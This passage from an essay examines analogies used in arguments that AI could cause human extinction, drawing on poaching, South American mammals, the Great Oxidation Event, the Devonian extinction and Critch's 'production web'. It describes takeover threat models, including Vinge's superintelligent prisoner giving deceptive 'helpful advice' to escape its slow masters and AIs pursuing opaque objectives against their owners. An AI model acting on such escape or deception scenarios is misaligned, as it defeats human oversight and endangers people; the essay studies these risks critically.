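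A poacher deliberately kills a rhino to take its horn, so the death of the individual animal is not a side effect. The extinction of the western black rhino was a side effect of many such killings, because no poacher needed the last one to die and the trade would have done better with a plentiful supply. Tegmark is right that hatred had nothing to do with it, but the lack of hatred doesn't mean that the poachers killed without intent. Listeners who hear "side effect" will probably picture something closer to Hawking's reservoir.

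The rhino therefore illustrates the use of victims as raw material, which is one of the weaker reasons to expect AI to cause human extinction. Rhino horn is scarce enough to have sometimes sold for more than its weight in gold, and nothing in a human body is that scarce.

The rhino example shows that humans did not act as one, which the gorilla sentence and the anthill story tend to obscure. Most people never wanted a rhino horn. Governments banned the trade across borders in the 1970s, and guards died protecting the animals, but a fairly small number of buyers and poachers were enough to finish off a subspecies. Guards had more success with the southern white rhino, which has recovered from fewer than a hundred animals around 1900 to about 15,000 now. In a multipolar AI economy, the corresponding worry would be that a few AIs could do enormous damage even if most were content to leave people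 alone, and the hope would be that some of the others would protect people.

The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in the Yangtze, is a better example of extinction as a true side effect. It disappeared from a river crowded with ships and fishing gear, and a survey in late 2006 found none. The main cause was probably accidental capture by fishers who were after something else. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) compares an accidental alien catastrophe to cases like this, and points out that humans have often failed to notice an endangered species until after it was gone. The California grizzly illustrates the third possibility, in which a species is killed because it is in the way. Settlers killed it off by the 1920s because it attacked their livestock and frightened them.

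A dolphin tangled in a fishing line would serve Tegmark's argument better than a rhino, because the fishers had no use for the dolphin. Speakers seldom use this example, perhaps because it is less striking.

### Moravec's marsupials

Moravec supported his rule about superior competitors with the history of mammals in South America. The continent was an island for most of the last 60 million years, and Moravec says that marsupials populated it, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals, whose young develop for longer in the womb, moved in from the north. They had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and methods of reproduction, and he says they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would surely do the same to humans if the market were completely free.

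In *Bill Joy's Fears*, a sceptical commentary on Joy's article, Kilty (2000) called the rule "utterly wrong". He argued that individuals almost never survive such encounters but species hang on, and that extinction does not depend only on meeting an abler competitor. It would still be a catastrophe if humanity hung on but lost most of its members. But Kilty was right to doubt the rule, and the fossil record gives further reasons that he did not mention.

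Moravec misidentifies South America's animals. Marsupials and their close relatives were the continent's main mammalian meat-eaters, but most of its large plant-eaters were placentals, as were its sloths, armadillos, monkeys and native rodents. The animals that looked most like deer or horses belonged to extinct groups of hoofed placentals. What happened when the continents joined was therefore not a simple contest between marsupials and placentals.

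The timing is wrong as well. The episode, which palaeontologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange, lasted for millions of years. Some animals crossed by island-hopping long before there was a continuous land bridge, which most researchers date to about 3 million years ago. These early migrants included ground sloths, which went north, and relatives of the raccoon, which went south.

The most instructive case is that of the pouched "tigers", or sparassodonts, a group of predators closely related to marsupials. The best known of them had sabre teeth like those of the later sabre-toothed cats. Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2013), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, compared the dates of the fossils and found that sparassodonts had been declining for millions of years before the large northern carnivores arrived. The sabre-toothed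 sparassodont vanished about 3 million years ago, and sabre-toothed cats appear in the South American record more than a million years after that. The cats therefore seem to have taken up a role that was already vacant, rather than outcompeting the sparassodont.

Moravec was right that the exchange ended up lopsided. About half of the mammal genera in South America today descend from northern immigrants, while only about a tenth of those in North America came from the south. *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo et al., 2020) traced the imbalance to unusually heavy extinctions among South American mammals, which left fewer lineages to spread north. Why so many died out is less certain. New predators and competitors may have contributed, and the climate was also becoming cooler and drier, which changed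 the vegetation that the native animals ate.

Many of the supposed losers survived for a long time. Giant sloths, armoured relatives of the armadillo and some of the native hoofed mammals lived beside the northern immigrants for more than two million years. They disappeared around 12,000 years ago, not long after humans reached the continent and while the climate was changing again. South America still has roughly a hundred species of marsupial, most of them opossums, and one opossum species has spread as far north as Canada.

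The interchange therefore supports a much weaker claim than Moravec's rule. When long-separated groups of animals meet, some lineages may die out and be replaced by others, over a period that can be longer than our species has existed. This is weak evidence about what robots would do to humans by 2100. The economic argument that Moravec attached to the marsupial example does not depend on the interchange. If machines could use land and energy more profitably than people could, and if price alone decided who got them, people who had only their labour to sell would be in serious difficulty. The replacement of horses by tractors is a closer parallel to that argument than anything in the fossil record.

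### Chimpanzees and mice

A more basic objection is to the inference from intelligence to control, which the animal examples were meant to support. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate. Greater intelligence is evidently not enough to give one species control over another. Richards and his colleagues add that less intelligent organisms have sometimes helped to wipe out more intelligent ones, as when the spread of land plants contributed to a mass extinction in the Devonian period.

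The usual reply is that a gap in intelligence matters only if it is large enough. On this view, chimpanzees are not intelligent enough relative to mice to outweigh the other factors that affect how they live, while humans are enormously more intelligent than rhinos. One defender adds that humans would probably never have threatened rhinos if they had been only slightly more intelligent, or even 500 percent more intelligent.

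That reply is plausible, but nobody has a scale on which one animal is 500 percent more intelligent than another. If we can tell that a gap is large enough only because one species ended up in control, the claim that large gaps bring control is true by definition and cannot be used to predict anything about AI. The defender has to say what the more intelligent mind can do that the other cannot.

Vinge's candidate is the ability to test plans in the imagination, and Ngo's is the ability to build complex societies and technology. Chimpanzees use tools, and young ones learn from their elders, but only humans have improved their tools over generations to the point of having rifles and bulldozers. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has had brains of roughly the modern size throughout, yet for nearly all of that time gorillas were in little danger from us. Individual intelligence seems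 to have been necessary for control over gorillas, but that control came with large populations, accumulated knowledge and guns.

If this is right, the important difference between humans and gorillas is that only humans have crossed the threshold of being able to build on one another's discoveries indefinitely. Chimpanzees and mice are both below it, which explains why the difference between them never mattered much. Humans and a future AI would both be above it, and the animal comparison includes no cases of that kind, except possibly Neanderthals. Researchers still disagree about how capable Neanderthals were and why they disappeared.

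A critic could take this as good news. People can study an AI, plan against it and write down what they learn, none of which gorillas can do about people. They can also decide not to build it, as Bostrom's remark about the first move implies. But being above the threshold has not protected people from one another, because large differences in power can open up between groups that can all build on their own discoveries. The Spanish soldiers who reached Mexico in 1519 were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, yet they overthrew the empire within about two years with the help of steel, horses, smallpox and many local allies.

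Vinge distinguished between a superintelligence that only thinks faster than humans and one that also thinks better. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without arriving at a single human insight. Speed does little for a mind below human level, but it could be decisive for one at or above it. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. After a few years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. The prisoner would be no wiser than an ordinary person, but the masters would have had only a few minutes to notice that anything was wrong.

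## The comparison with the Great Oxidation Event

The analogies with builders, poachers and Vinge's prisoner all involve beings with minds, and the comparison with gorillas depends on humans being more intelligent. Cyanobacteria have no minds. If they still poisoned most of the life around them, then an activity can ruin the world for others without anyone understanding it, and how intelligent an AI would be matters less. But geologists know far more about the rise in oxygen than about what it killed.

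### How the oxygen built up

Cyanobacteria use the energy of sunlight to split water. They combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make sugars, and they release the oxygen. In shorthand, with CH₂O standing for organic matter:

CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

Older kinds of photosynthesis needed ingredients scarcer than water, such as hydrogen sulphide. A microbe that could use water could live almost anywhere with light and nutrients.

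When something eats a cyanobacterium, or its remains rot in the presence of oxygen, the reaction reverses and the oxygen goes back into carbon dioxide and water. Surplus oxygen remains only if mud buries some of the organic matter first.

For a very long time, other chemicals used up this surplus oxygen. It reacted with iron dissolved in the sea, which sank as rust-like minerals, and with hydrogen and other gases from volcanoes. *Crystals Indicate Early Earth Was a “Sponge” for Oxygen* (Metcalfe, 2026) describes new evidence from tiny inclusions in zircon crystals. The evidence suggests that oxygen from cyanobacteria was already changing the Earth's chemistry 3.4 billion years ago, about a billion years before the atmosphere changed for good.

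Volcanoes kept supplying fresh gases that consumed oxygen, so the popular account, in which iron and other minerals eventually absorbed all the oxygen they could, is a little misleading. *Mantle data imply a decline of oxidizable volcanic gases* describes the balance on which many hypotheses rely, between the rate at which oxygen was produced and the rate at which other chemicals consumed it. A decline in volcanic gases would have slowed consumption. *Rethinking the Paleoproterozoic Great Oxidation Event* (2012) instead proposes that production rose, because a burst of continent formation between 2.7 and 2.4 billion years ago washed nutrients into the surface ocean and reduced the ultraviolet light there, allowing cyanobacteria to multiply. Nobody yet knows why oxygen took so long to build up.

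If the processes that removed oxygen weakened, cyanobacteria may have produced it at much the same rate for a long time before it became a problem. An economy could likewise become dangerous without growing, if whatever had been absorbing its harm stopped doing so. The comparison with AI usually assumes instead a growing population whose waste eventually exceeds what its surroundings can absorb.

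Geologists date the Great Oxidation Event mainly from sulphur isotopes in rocks. In air without oxygen, ultraviolet light acting on sulphur gases produces an unusual mix of these isotopes. Rocks formed after oxygen passed roughly a millionth of today's level lack this mix. On this evidence, *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth’s Great Oxidation Episode* (Alcott, Mills and colleagues, 2026) dates the event from about 2.43 to 2.06 billion years ago, a span of about 370 million years.

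A millionth of today's oxygen level is only about 0.2 parts per million of air, which most modern anaerobes, the microbes that live without oxygen, could probably tolerate. The harm would have come later, when oxygen rose much further, but estimates of that rise vary widely. *Dynamics of the Great Oxidation Event from a 3D photochemical-climate model* (2022) gives a peak of about 10 percent of today's level, around 2.2 billion years ago. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* gives a range of 1 to 40 percent, followed by a collapse. *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event* reports little consensus about how fast or how far oxygen rose, although researchers at first thought that the sulphur signal had vanished in a single transition of 1 to 10 million years.

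Alcott and colleagues explain some of the ups and downs in oxygen by following phosphorus, a nutrient that limits growth in the sea. They studied South African rocks laid down after a great glaciation. Melting ice probably sent a pulse of phosphorus into the ocean, photosynthesis increased, and oxygen rose. The oxygen weathered rocks on land, which washed sulphate into the sea. Microbes in oxygen-free water turned the sulphate into hydrogen sulphide, which released more phosphorus from the mud and fed further growth. When the sulphate ran low, iron minerals trapped the phosphorus again and oxygen production fell. The process was self-limiting for a while, though no organism intended this.

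### The ice ages

*Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* reports at least three and possibly four global-scale glaciations in this period. Alcott and colleagues think the earlier ones may have frozen the planet almost entirely, a condition geologists call Snowball Earth, while the last was more regional.

The best-known explanation for the cold is that cyanobacteria also caused it, by producing oxygen. The early sun was fainter than today's, and methane, a strong greenhouse gas, may have kept the Earth warm. Oxygen destroys methane and leaves carbon dioxide, which traps much less heat per molecule. According to Grist, the cold became so severe that it threatened the cyanobacteria themselves.

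That bacteria froze the planet is a reasonable hypothesis, but speakers who use it to warn about side effects that hurt whoever caused them are wrong to present it as a finding. The explanation depends on how much methane the air contained, which is uncertain, and glaciation may also have affected oxygen levels. In the South African rocks, oxygen rose after the ice melted, apparently because of the melting. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* concludes that the causal relationship and mechanisms "remain obscure".

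### Whether it was a mass extinction

*The Grass of the Universe* (2024) states without qualification that the oxygen led to a mass extinction of anaerobic organisms, and Grist writes that countless species died. There is good reason to expect many deaths. Oxygen forms reactive molecules that damage proteins and DNA, and microbes without defences against them stop growing or die.

But nobody knows whether the Great Oxidation Event wiped out a tenth of species or three quarters of them. Palaeontologists usually measure a mass extinction by comparing fossils from before and after it, and most of those fossils are shells, bones or teeth. Microbes have none of these, few of them fossilise, and very different species can look identical when they do, so there is no list of the species alive 2.5 billion years ago.

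Evidence from the period suggests that the losses might have been smaller than the popular account implies. Oxygen was present in patches of the surface ocean long before it built up in the atmosphere, so microbes living nearby had time to evolve defences. Studies trace one enzyme that neutralises reactive oxygen to the common ancestor of all cyanobacteria, which lived before the event. The deep ocean also stayed mostly free of oxygen throughout, as Alcott and colleagues point out, so anaerobes that lost the sunlit surface could still live in most of the sea.

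The most direct evidence of a large die-off comes from the end of the event. In 2019, Malcolm Hodgskiss and colleagues inferred from sulphate minerals in Canada that the total output of photosynthesis fell steeply about 2 billion years ago, probably because nutrients had run short. Their finding concerns the amount of life rather than the number of species, and they do not attribute the decline to oxygen poisoning.

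Anaerobes are still common, living in swamps, sea-floor mud and rock deep underground, and in enormous numbers in the human gut. Science Focus, a magazine from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes another way of surviving. Some cells engulfed smaller ones that could already use oxygen, and the smaller cells' descendants are the mitochondria that now release energy in animals and plants.

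The event is therefore strong evidence that living things can transform a planet's atmosphere. *Sustainability and the Astrobiological Perspective* (2013) uses it as a precedent for what a species with energy-hungry technology might do. It is much weaker evidence that organisms' waste can cause extinctions, because the extinction is an inference from the chemistry. Anyone who uses the comparison to forecast human extinction also has to explain why people would have nowhere to retreat to. They might have nowhere, since they need food and breathable air and cannot live in mud, but the anaerobes provide no evidence of that.

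### Who has applied it to AI

The comparison is rare in the debate about AI. The writers who made the anthill and gorilla analogies famous do not rely on it, and most examples come from blogs.

*Climate Change Is The Birth Of AI* makes the comparison most explicitly, calling the oxygen event "the historical parallel". It argues that machines burn most of the carbon, and that historians will one day attribute the emissions to them rather than to people, just as biologists attribute the oxygen to cyanobacteria rather than to the microbes they evolved from. In its story, the machines learn to limit their consumption and leave for the stars, while humans live on with their pyramids and their Shakespeare on a "zoo-planet". The humans' fate is closer to that of Butler's well-kept horses than to extinction.

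*the virus*, on the website of the novelist Hugh Howey, tells a similar story about an ancient kind of self-replication that crowded out almost all others. It predicts that a digital version, with "no evil actor on the stage", will wipe out the current electronic ecosystem, causing great financial losses and perhaps deaths. It doesn't predict human extinction either. You On AI Field Guide's *The Great Oxygenation Event* calls applying the pattern to AI controversial, but few people have applied it, so there has been little controversy.

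Other writing about AI or technology uses the history of oxygen for different purposes. *The Grass of the Universe* follows the geologist Peter Haff in treating technology as a new layer of the Earth, and compares all of industry to cyanobacteria, since both are very good at extracting energy and bad at dealing with the waste. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* draws the calmer lesson that evolution works by increments. Low oxygen had kept life small for most of the Earth's history, but whales and redwoods did not appear as soon as oxygen rose.

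### Critch's production web

The best-developed arguments of this form don't use the comparison with microbes. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the story about automated firms that trade with one another until people run out of farmland, water and air. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) calls this network of firms the "production web" and gives several versions of the story. In one version, which also ends in human extinction, the banks keep pace by automating themselves, and governments demand regular reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow them or fall behind.

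Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out each step. An everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than stopping one person from going. Critch thinks that fixing or shutting down a particular AI system or company might similarly fail, because a competitor would take over its role. The remedy would have to weaken competitive pressure and include AIs that strongly prefer not to drive people extinct.

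Cyanobacteria fit this description well. Destroying one colony would not have changed the atmosphere, because another would have used its light and phosphorus.

Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a firm whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also be fully automated, and would trade and produce just as efficiently as the others. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If there is no such point, competition alone does not kill anyone, and the damage must come from AIs that pursue something their owners don't want. Critch's story does include such AIs. The firms' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training shaped to yield productive business, and people discover too late that these objectives conflict with human survival.

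Christiano's point narrows the story without refuting it. A firm can serve its shareholders faithfully and still do harm that falls mostly on other people, as a factory does when it pollutes a river its owners don't drink from. If every firm does this, the shareholders suffer too, but no single firm can prevent it by behaving well. The story could therefore happen even if the AIs were perfectly obedient, but government would have to fail at its job of making polluters pay, and keep failing as the harm became obvious to voters and shareholders.

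Oxygen is an unlikely item on Critch's list of what might run out. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. Burning all the fossil fuel we are likely to find would use up only a few percent, and rusting the world's current steel output every year would take more than a million years to use up the rest. Farmland and fresh water are much easier to take, since people already compete for both.

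*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) places this kind of scenario in a wider scheme. It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts cases by who intends the killing: states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, an AI, or no one. The categories are exhaustive by construction, so they do not show which kind is likely. The taxonomy responds to people who accept that AI might be dangerous but ask how it could kill everyone.

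In their unintentional story, robots become popular companions, then win legal rights. By 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon outnumber human voters and become the main producers and consumers of goods. Landowners find that solar panels pay better than crops. Food grows scarce, and pollution in some regions reaches levels toxic to people but harmless to machines. The world abandons agriculture, and most of the remaining humans starve within a few years. Critch and Tsimerman present this future as avoidable but leave out the political question of how to avoid it.

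The pollution in this story resembles the oxygen event. The loss of farmland is closer to Moravec's argument, in which people cannot afford what machines can pay for. When some of the hungry humans turn to violent protest, machines kill them "as pests", which resembles neither. The story is about unintended death, but it probably needed this deliberate killing because people, unlike the anaerobes, would object to what was happening to them. A process that starved people would have to overpower them or move too fast for them to respond.

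### Whether machines would change their surroundings

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, goes further than Critch. His argument, called substrate-needs convergence, is meant to show that human extinction would be inevitable. The substrate is the physical material that an AI runs on.

The argument begins with the fact that hardware wears out. An AI that maintained itself without people would have to replace its own parts, so it would include mines, chemical plants and chip factories as well as computers. These parts would vary, and they would affect their surroundings in many ways. Some effects would happen to make it easier to keep or copy the parts that caused them, and those parts would become more common. Over time, the system would make its environment more suitable for machines, even if no AI planned this.

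Machines and people need different conditions. Human bodies depend on delicate chemical reactions that work only in a narrow range of temperatures. Chips are useful because they hardly react, and making them takes great heat and poisonous chemicals. Water and oxygen corrode metal. Landry claims that no control system could detect and correct all of such machinery's effects on the world, so selection would act on the effects it missed until conditions left the range in which humans can live. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

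One reader of Landry's argument suggested that a machine ecology might displace the biological one, as oxygen-using life is thought to have displaced most anaerobes. The reader found this plausible but not inevitable, since machines could, for example, work elsewhere in the solar system, and human societies have sometimes resisted dangerous incentives for generations. Someone replying on Landry's behalf said that some machines would always stay behind because leaving takes a lot of resources.

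The argument's weakest step is inferring that a system cannot control the fatal effects because it cannot control every effect. Nobody can track everything a factory does to its surroundings, but to keep people alive, a control system only has to keep a fairly short list of things within limits, including temperature, air, water, food and the worst poisons. Defenders reply that the danger lies in subtler conditions that nobody is measuring. But few effects are likely to be too subtle to detect and still kill everyone, everywhere, before anyone traces the cause.

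Existing factories also suggest that machines don't need a different planet. A chip plant creates its furnace heat and vacuum inside small chambers, in rooms kept near room temperature, because changing a chamber is much cheaper than changing a climate. The argument would therefore be more convincing if it claimed only that machines could tolerate a hotter or more poisonous world, and that whoever ran them would save money by not preventing it.

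### What the comparison adds and where it fails

In this form, the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. The machines would only need to be able to run mines, factories and power stations. They could cause a disaster without a leader, a plan to seize power or any wish to hurt people, if their activity grew, gave off something harmful and met no effective limit. Doubting that AIs will ever outwit humanity, or that one AI will defeat all the others, therefore doesn't answer the argument.

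But removing intelligence from the argument makes it harder to explain why people would let the process continue. In Critch's story, by the time everyone agrees that the firms are a threat, their facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. By then, something very like a takeover has happened. The comparison with cyanobacteria explains how the damage could begin without a takeover, but other arguments are needed to explain the loss of control.

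Foresight is the most obvious difference. According to an essay from Antikythera, a think tank that studies computing on a planetary scale, early life made our oxygen "blindly", whereas intelligence now lets the planet's inhabitants forecast what they will do to it. Grist notes that the microbes could not have stopped even if they had been warned far in advance. People sometimes can, as they did after chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase out the gases in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. The warnings about carbon dioxide came earlier, but the response has been much weaker, mainly because fossil fuels were worth far more to the economy than spray cans. An AI economy that produced most of the world's goods would be more like fossil fuels in this respect.

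The two cases also differ in timing, though this difference doesn't favour one side as clearly. The oxygen transition took at least a million years, even by the fastest estimates. That gave microbes, many of which can divide within days, an enormous number of generations in which to adapt or move. People could not adapt biologically to a change that took decades, but they can respond without evolving. They can act before the machines are built, or while the machines still depend on human workers and suppliers. The time they would have depends on the rate of growth.

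### An example with waste heat

Christiano's concern about machines that industrialise as fast as they can is easiest to assess with arithmetic, though the arithmetic here is not a forecast. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, so a large enough economy would warm the planet even if it emitted no greenhouse gases.

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, which comes to roughly 122,000 terawatts. One percent of that is 1,220 terawatts, or 61 times present use. At 30 percent growth a year, the number of years needed is

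ln(61) ÷ ln(1.3) ≈ 15.7

Ten percent is 610 times present use, which growth at that rate would reach after 24.4 years. Slower growth changes the answer a great deal:

| Growth in energy use | Doubling time | Years until waste heat is 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 208 | 324 |
| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 43 | 67 |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 16 | 24 |

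The top row is close to the long-run historical rate. Thirty percent is a common threshold for "explosive" economic growth in discussions of AI. That threshold usually refers to output, though, which could grow faster than energy use if machines became more efficient.

If the Earth has to radiate 1 percent more heat, its temperature has to rise by about a quarter of 1 percent, because the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth radiates to space as if it were at 255 kelvin, so this is a warming of roughly 0.6°C. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and other feedbacks add to this. A standard estimate of about 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide implies a total warming of nearly 2°C.

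At 10 percent, the same calculation gives about 6°C of warming without feedbacks, roughly the difference between the last ice age and the recent past. With feedbacks it gives nearly 20°C, though this applies the rule far outside the range of climates scientists have tested it on. Either would be a catastrophe, and the higher figure would make much of the Earth too hot for people to survive outdoors. The oceans would delay the full effect by decades or longer, so some of the warming would come after energy use had stopped growing.

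Growth could continue that far only if it got past several limits that normally stop it, the first of which is fuel. At 30 percent growth, proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would run out in about 11 years if they supplied all the energy. That is before waste heat reached even 1 percent, and their carbon dioxide would already have done more damage than the heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than the surface they cover. Their output is also limited by the amount of sunlight that reaches them. The growth would therefore need a vast expansion of nuclear power, probably including fusion, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down.

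An economy able to build those things could probably also put its factories in space, where sunlight is plentiful and waste heat would not warm the Earth. The scenario therefore requires that building on Earth remain cheaper or quicker, and that the machines' operators accept the rising cost of cooling computers on a hotter planet. Governments would also have to fail to tax or cap the heat, even though power stations are easy to find and their output is easy to measure.

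None of these failures requires a clever or hostile AI, but they would all have to happen together and quickly. At 30 percent annual growth, waste heat would pass 0.1 percent of absorbed sunlight after about seven years, when the extra warming would still be only about a fifth of a degree. Governments that waited for the heat to become obvious would then have less than nine years before it reached 1 percent, and less than nine more before it reached 10 percent.

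## Whether the extinction record supports the comparisons

Speakers choose anthills, gorillas and cyanobacteria because each illustrates their point well. The wider extinction record is a fairer test of these comparisons, and both critics and defenders have appealed to it.

The critics' best-known appeal to the extinction record is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine in 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They reject the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. They argue that most extinctions follow changes in the environment. When one species does drive another extinct, they say, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the climate or the other species' niche until that species cannot survive. They know of no species except humans that has driven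 a less intelligent one extinct, and conclude that none of the three routes applies "to AI as it stands".

AI in 2023 could not hunt people or run a mine, so the conclusion was reasonable at the time. The list of routes is less reassuring, because the lost farmland and toxic pollution in Critch and Tsimerman's story cover two of the three.

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. According to the post, people have caused extinctions on every continent they have settled, usually soon after arriving, and the victims were mostly large mammals that competed with people directly or indirectly. From this, it concludes that intelligent agents can outcompete unintelligent ones and that direct competition increases the danger.

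A commenter on the post adds that humans wiped out every other upright, large-brained ape of the past seven million years. That can't be true of most of them. The commenter's examples include *Ardipithecus*, which lived more than four million years ago, long before our species existed, and *Homo habilis*, which may have been one of our ancestors.

The essay and the post disagree less than they seem to, because they address different stages of the same causal chain. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, separate the proximate cause of an extinction from its ultimate cause. In their illustration, congested lungs are the proximate cause of a patient's death, and a Covid infection is the ultimate cause. Richards and his colleagues list proximate causes, whereas the forum post is about what led to them. When a rat eats the last eggs of an island bird,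 the rat's intelligence hardly matters, but it took intelligence to build the ship that brought the rat there.

### The Devonian plants

The essay's main example is the spread of land plants in the Late Devonian, about 372 million years ago, which may have helped cause one of the five largest mass extinctions. Richards and colleagues say that three quarters of all species died out, and that many of them were probably more intelligent than plants.

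Many of the victims were not very intelligent either. The extinction hit reef animals especially hard, including the stromatoporoids, an extinct group of sponges, and sponges have no brains. The armoured fish that died out later in the period are a better example because they had brains.

If plants caused the Devonian die-off, they caused an enormous extinction as a side effect, since they gained nothing from killing sea creatures. The example therefore also supports the oxygen comparison, and it undermines the gorilla comparison's assumption that intelligence decides who survives. Unlike the oxygen event, the Devonian die-off left fossils that palaeontologists can count.

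In the proposed mechanism, roots broke up rock and helped form deep soils. Rain washed phosphorus and other nutrients from the new soils into the sea, where they fed huge blooms of algae. When the algae died, their decay used up the oxygen in the water. Mud buried some of the dead matter, which took carbon out of circulation, lowered the carbon dioxide in the air and cooled the planet.

Thomas Algeo has argued for this account since the 1990s, and his review with Shen makes the strongest case for it. Carbon isotopes show that carbon was being buried, and the climate had been cooling for tens of millions of years, whereas giant volcanic eruptions release carbon and warm the planet over the long run. The volcanic regions of about the right age are modest in size and poorly dated, and two impact craters once considered promising candidates are at least five million years too old.

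Algeo and Shen also admit that there is no clear evidence of an important new group of plants appearing just before the crisis, and that studies disagree about whether weathering increased at the time. They reply that the plants may have evolved in a poorly studied region and spread later. That is reasonable, since the fossil record of land plants is patchy, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

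Newer evidence supports parts of the chain. The Geological Society of America's *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants* describes a study of phosphorus in ancient lake beds, which suggests that forests released nutrients in bursts as they spread. The study covered only one region. Filippelli, Smart and colleagues (2023) attribute the extinction partly to volcanoes in *Land plant evolution and volcanism led to the Late Devonian mass extinction*. The University of Western Australia's *Phosphorus spikes linked to ancient marine mass extinctions* (2026) reports short pulses of phosphorus in the sea that coincided with falling oxygen, cooling and the loss of species, but the pulses alone do not show what released the phosphorus.

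*Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events during the Late Devonian* finds that forest fires increased only after the water had lost its oxygen, which casts doubt on some researchers' view that the fires helped start the crisis by washing nutrients into the sea. This finding does not affect the argument about roots and soils. However, *Precisely dating the Frasnian–Famennian boundary* still describes the ultimate cause as debated, so a careful speaker should say that plants *may* have caused the extinction.

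Hatfield, Allen and colleagues note in *The Greatest Extinction Event in 66 Million Years?* that diversity fell in the Late Devonian partly because fewer new species were forming. If plants contributed to the decline by slowing the formation of new species, they would be a poor parallel for machines that killed existing people.

Algeo and Shen put the Devonian crisis in the same category as the Great Oxidation Event and the extinctions that humans are causing now. In each, something new in the history of life (technology, in the human case) upset the conditions for everything else. They also suggest that nearly every major milestone in evolution led to a mass extinction. This goes beyond the evidence, though it will alarm anyone who regards AI as the next milestone. They concede that signs of mass extinction among early microbes are scant. Flowering plants, and much later grasses, also transformed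 the land, and neither is known to have caused a mass extinction.

### When people arrived

The evidence about humans is much more recent. Palaeontologists call animals heavier than about 44 kilograms "megafauna". Hatfield and colleagues report that nearly two thirds of the world's genera (groups of closely related species) of large vertebrates had died out by 11,700 years ago. The losses included mammoths, giant ground sloths and, in Australia, a relative of the wombat as heavy as a rhino.

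The extinction dates roughly follow the spread of people. Algeo and Shen date the losses to about 50,000 years ago in Australasia and between 15,000 and 13,000 years ago in the Americas. The losses in Madagascar came about 2,000 years ago, and those in New Zealand about 800 years ago.

Climate is the main alternative explanation. People reached much of the Americas as the last ice age was ending, so the effects of humans and climate are hard to separate there. The best argument for blaming people is that American animals had survived the ends of several earlier ice ages without comparable losses. New Zealand is a clearer case because its giant flightless moas vanished within a couple of centuries of human settlement, when the climate was not changing dramatically.

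The forum post treats the matter as settled. Under Do the Math's *Is the 6ME Hyperbole?*, a blog post about the current extinctions, a commenter quotes the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning, who considers the dominant role of humans one of the clearest patterns in ecology. Hatfield and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the timing heavily implicates people but that researchers still dispute how much hunting, climate and human changes to the landscape each contributed, especially for particular species. Few researchers would now exclude humans as a cause.

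Slow breeding makes it easier for small bands with spears to wipe out animals the size of elephants, which cannot quickly replace losses that rabbits could make up within a season. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population of 10,000 large animals can grow by at most 4 percent a year and that hunters kill 5 percent of it each year. The population then shrinks by about 1 percent a year, halves every 69 years and reaches its last animal after roughly 900. Someone who hunted for forty years would see the herds shrink by about a third and might attribute the decline to the weather, although the whole episode would look sudden to a geologist.

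The example assumes that hunters keep killing the same share of the animals as they become rare. People who ate only mammoth would have declined along with it, but people who lived mainly on deer, fish and plants could keep killing any mammoth they met and would have lost little when the mammoths were gone. So a species is in more danger from a hunter who doesn't need it, provided the hunter still finds it worth killing. The poachers who killed the last western black rhinos, for example, had other ways to make a living.

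Africa lost far fewer of its large animals in this period. The usual explanation is that they had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors, and were wary of them long before hunting became efficient. The forum post treats this as a hopeful sign that people and AI could adapt to each other. It might be one if AI improves slowly enough for people to learn from each generation of systems how to handle the next. But African animals became cautious over hundreds of thousands of years, largely because the incautious ones died, and people would need to learn much faster, from mistakes that most of them survived.

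People who later settled islands brought rats with them. Hatfield and colleagues cite an estimate that human colonisation of the Pacific drove about 1,000 bird species extinct. Worldwide, about 12 percent of bird species have gone extinct in the past 130,000 years, most of them on islands.

### Since 1500

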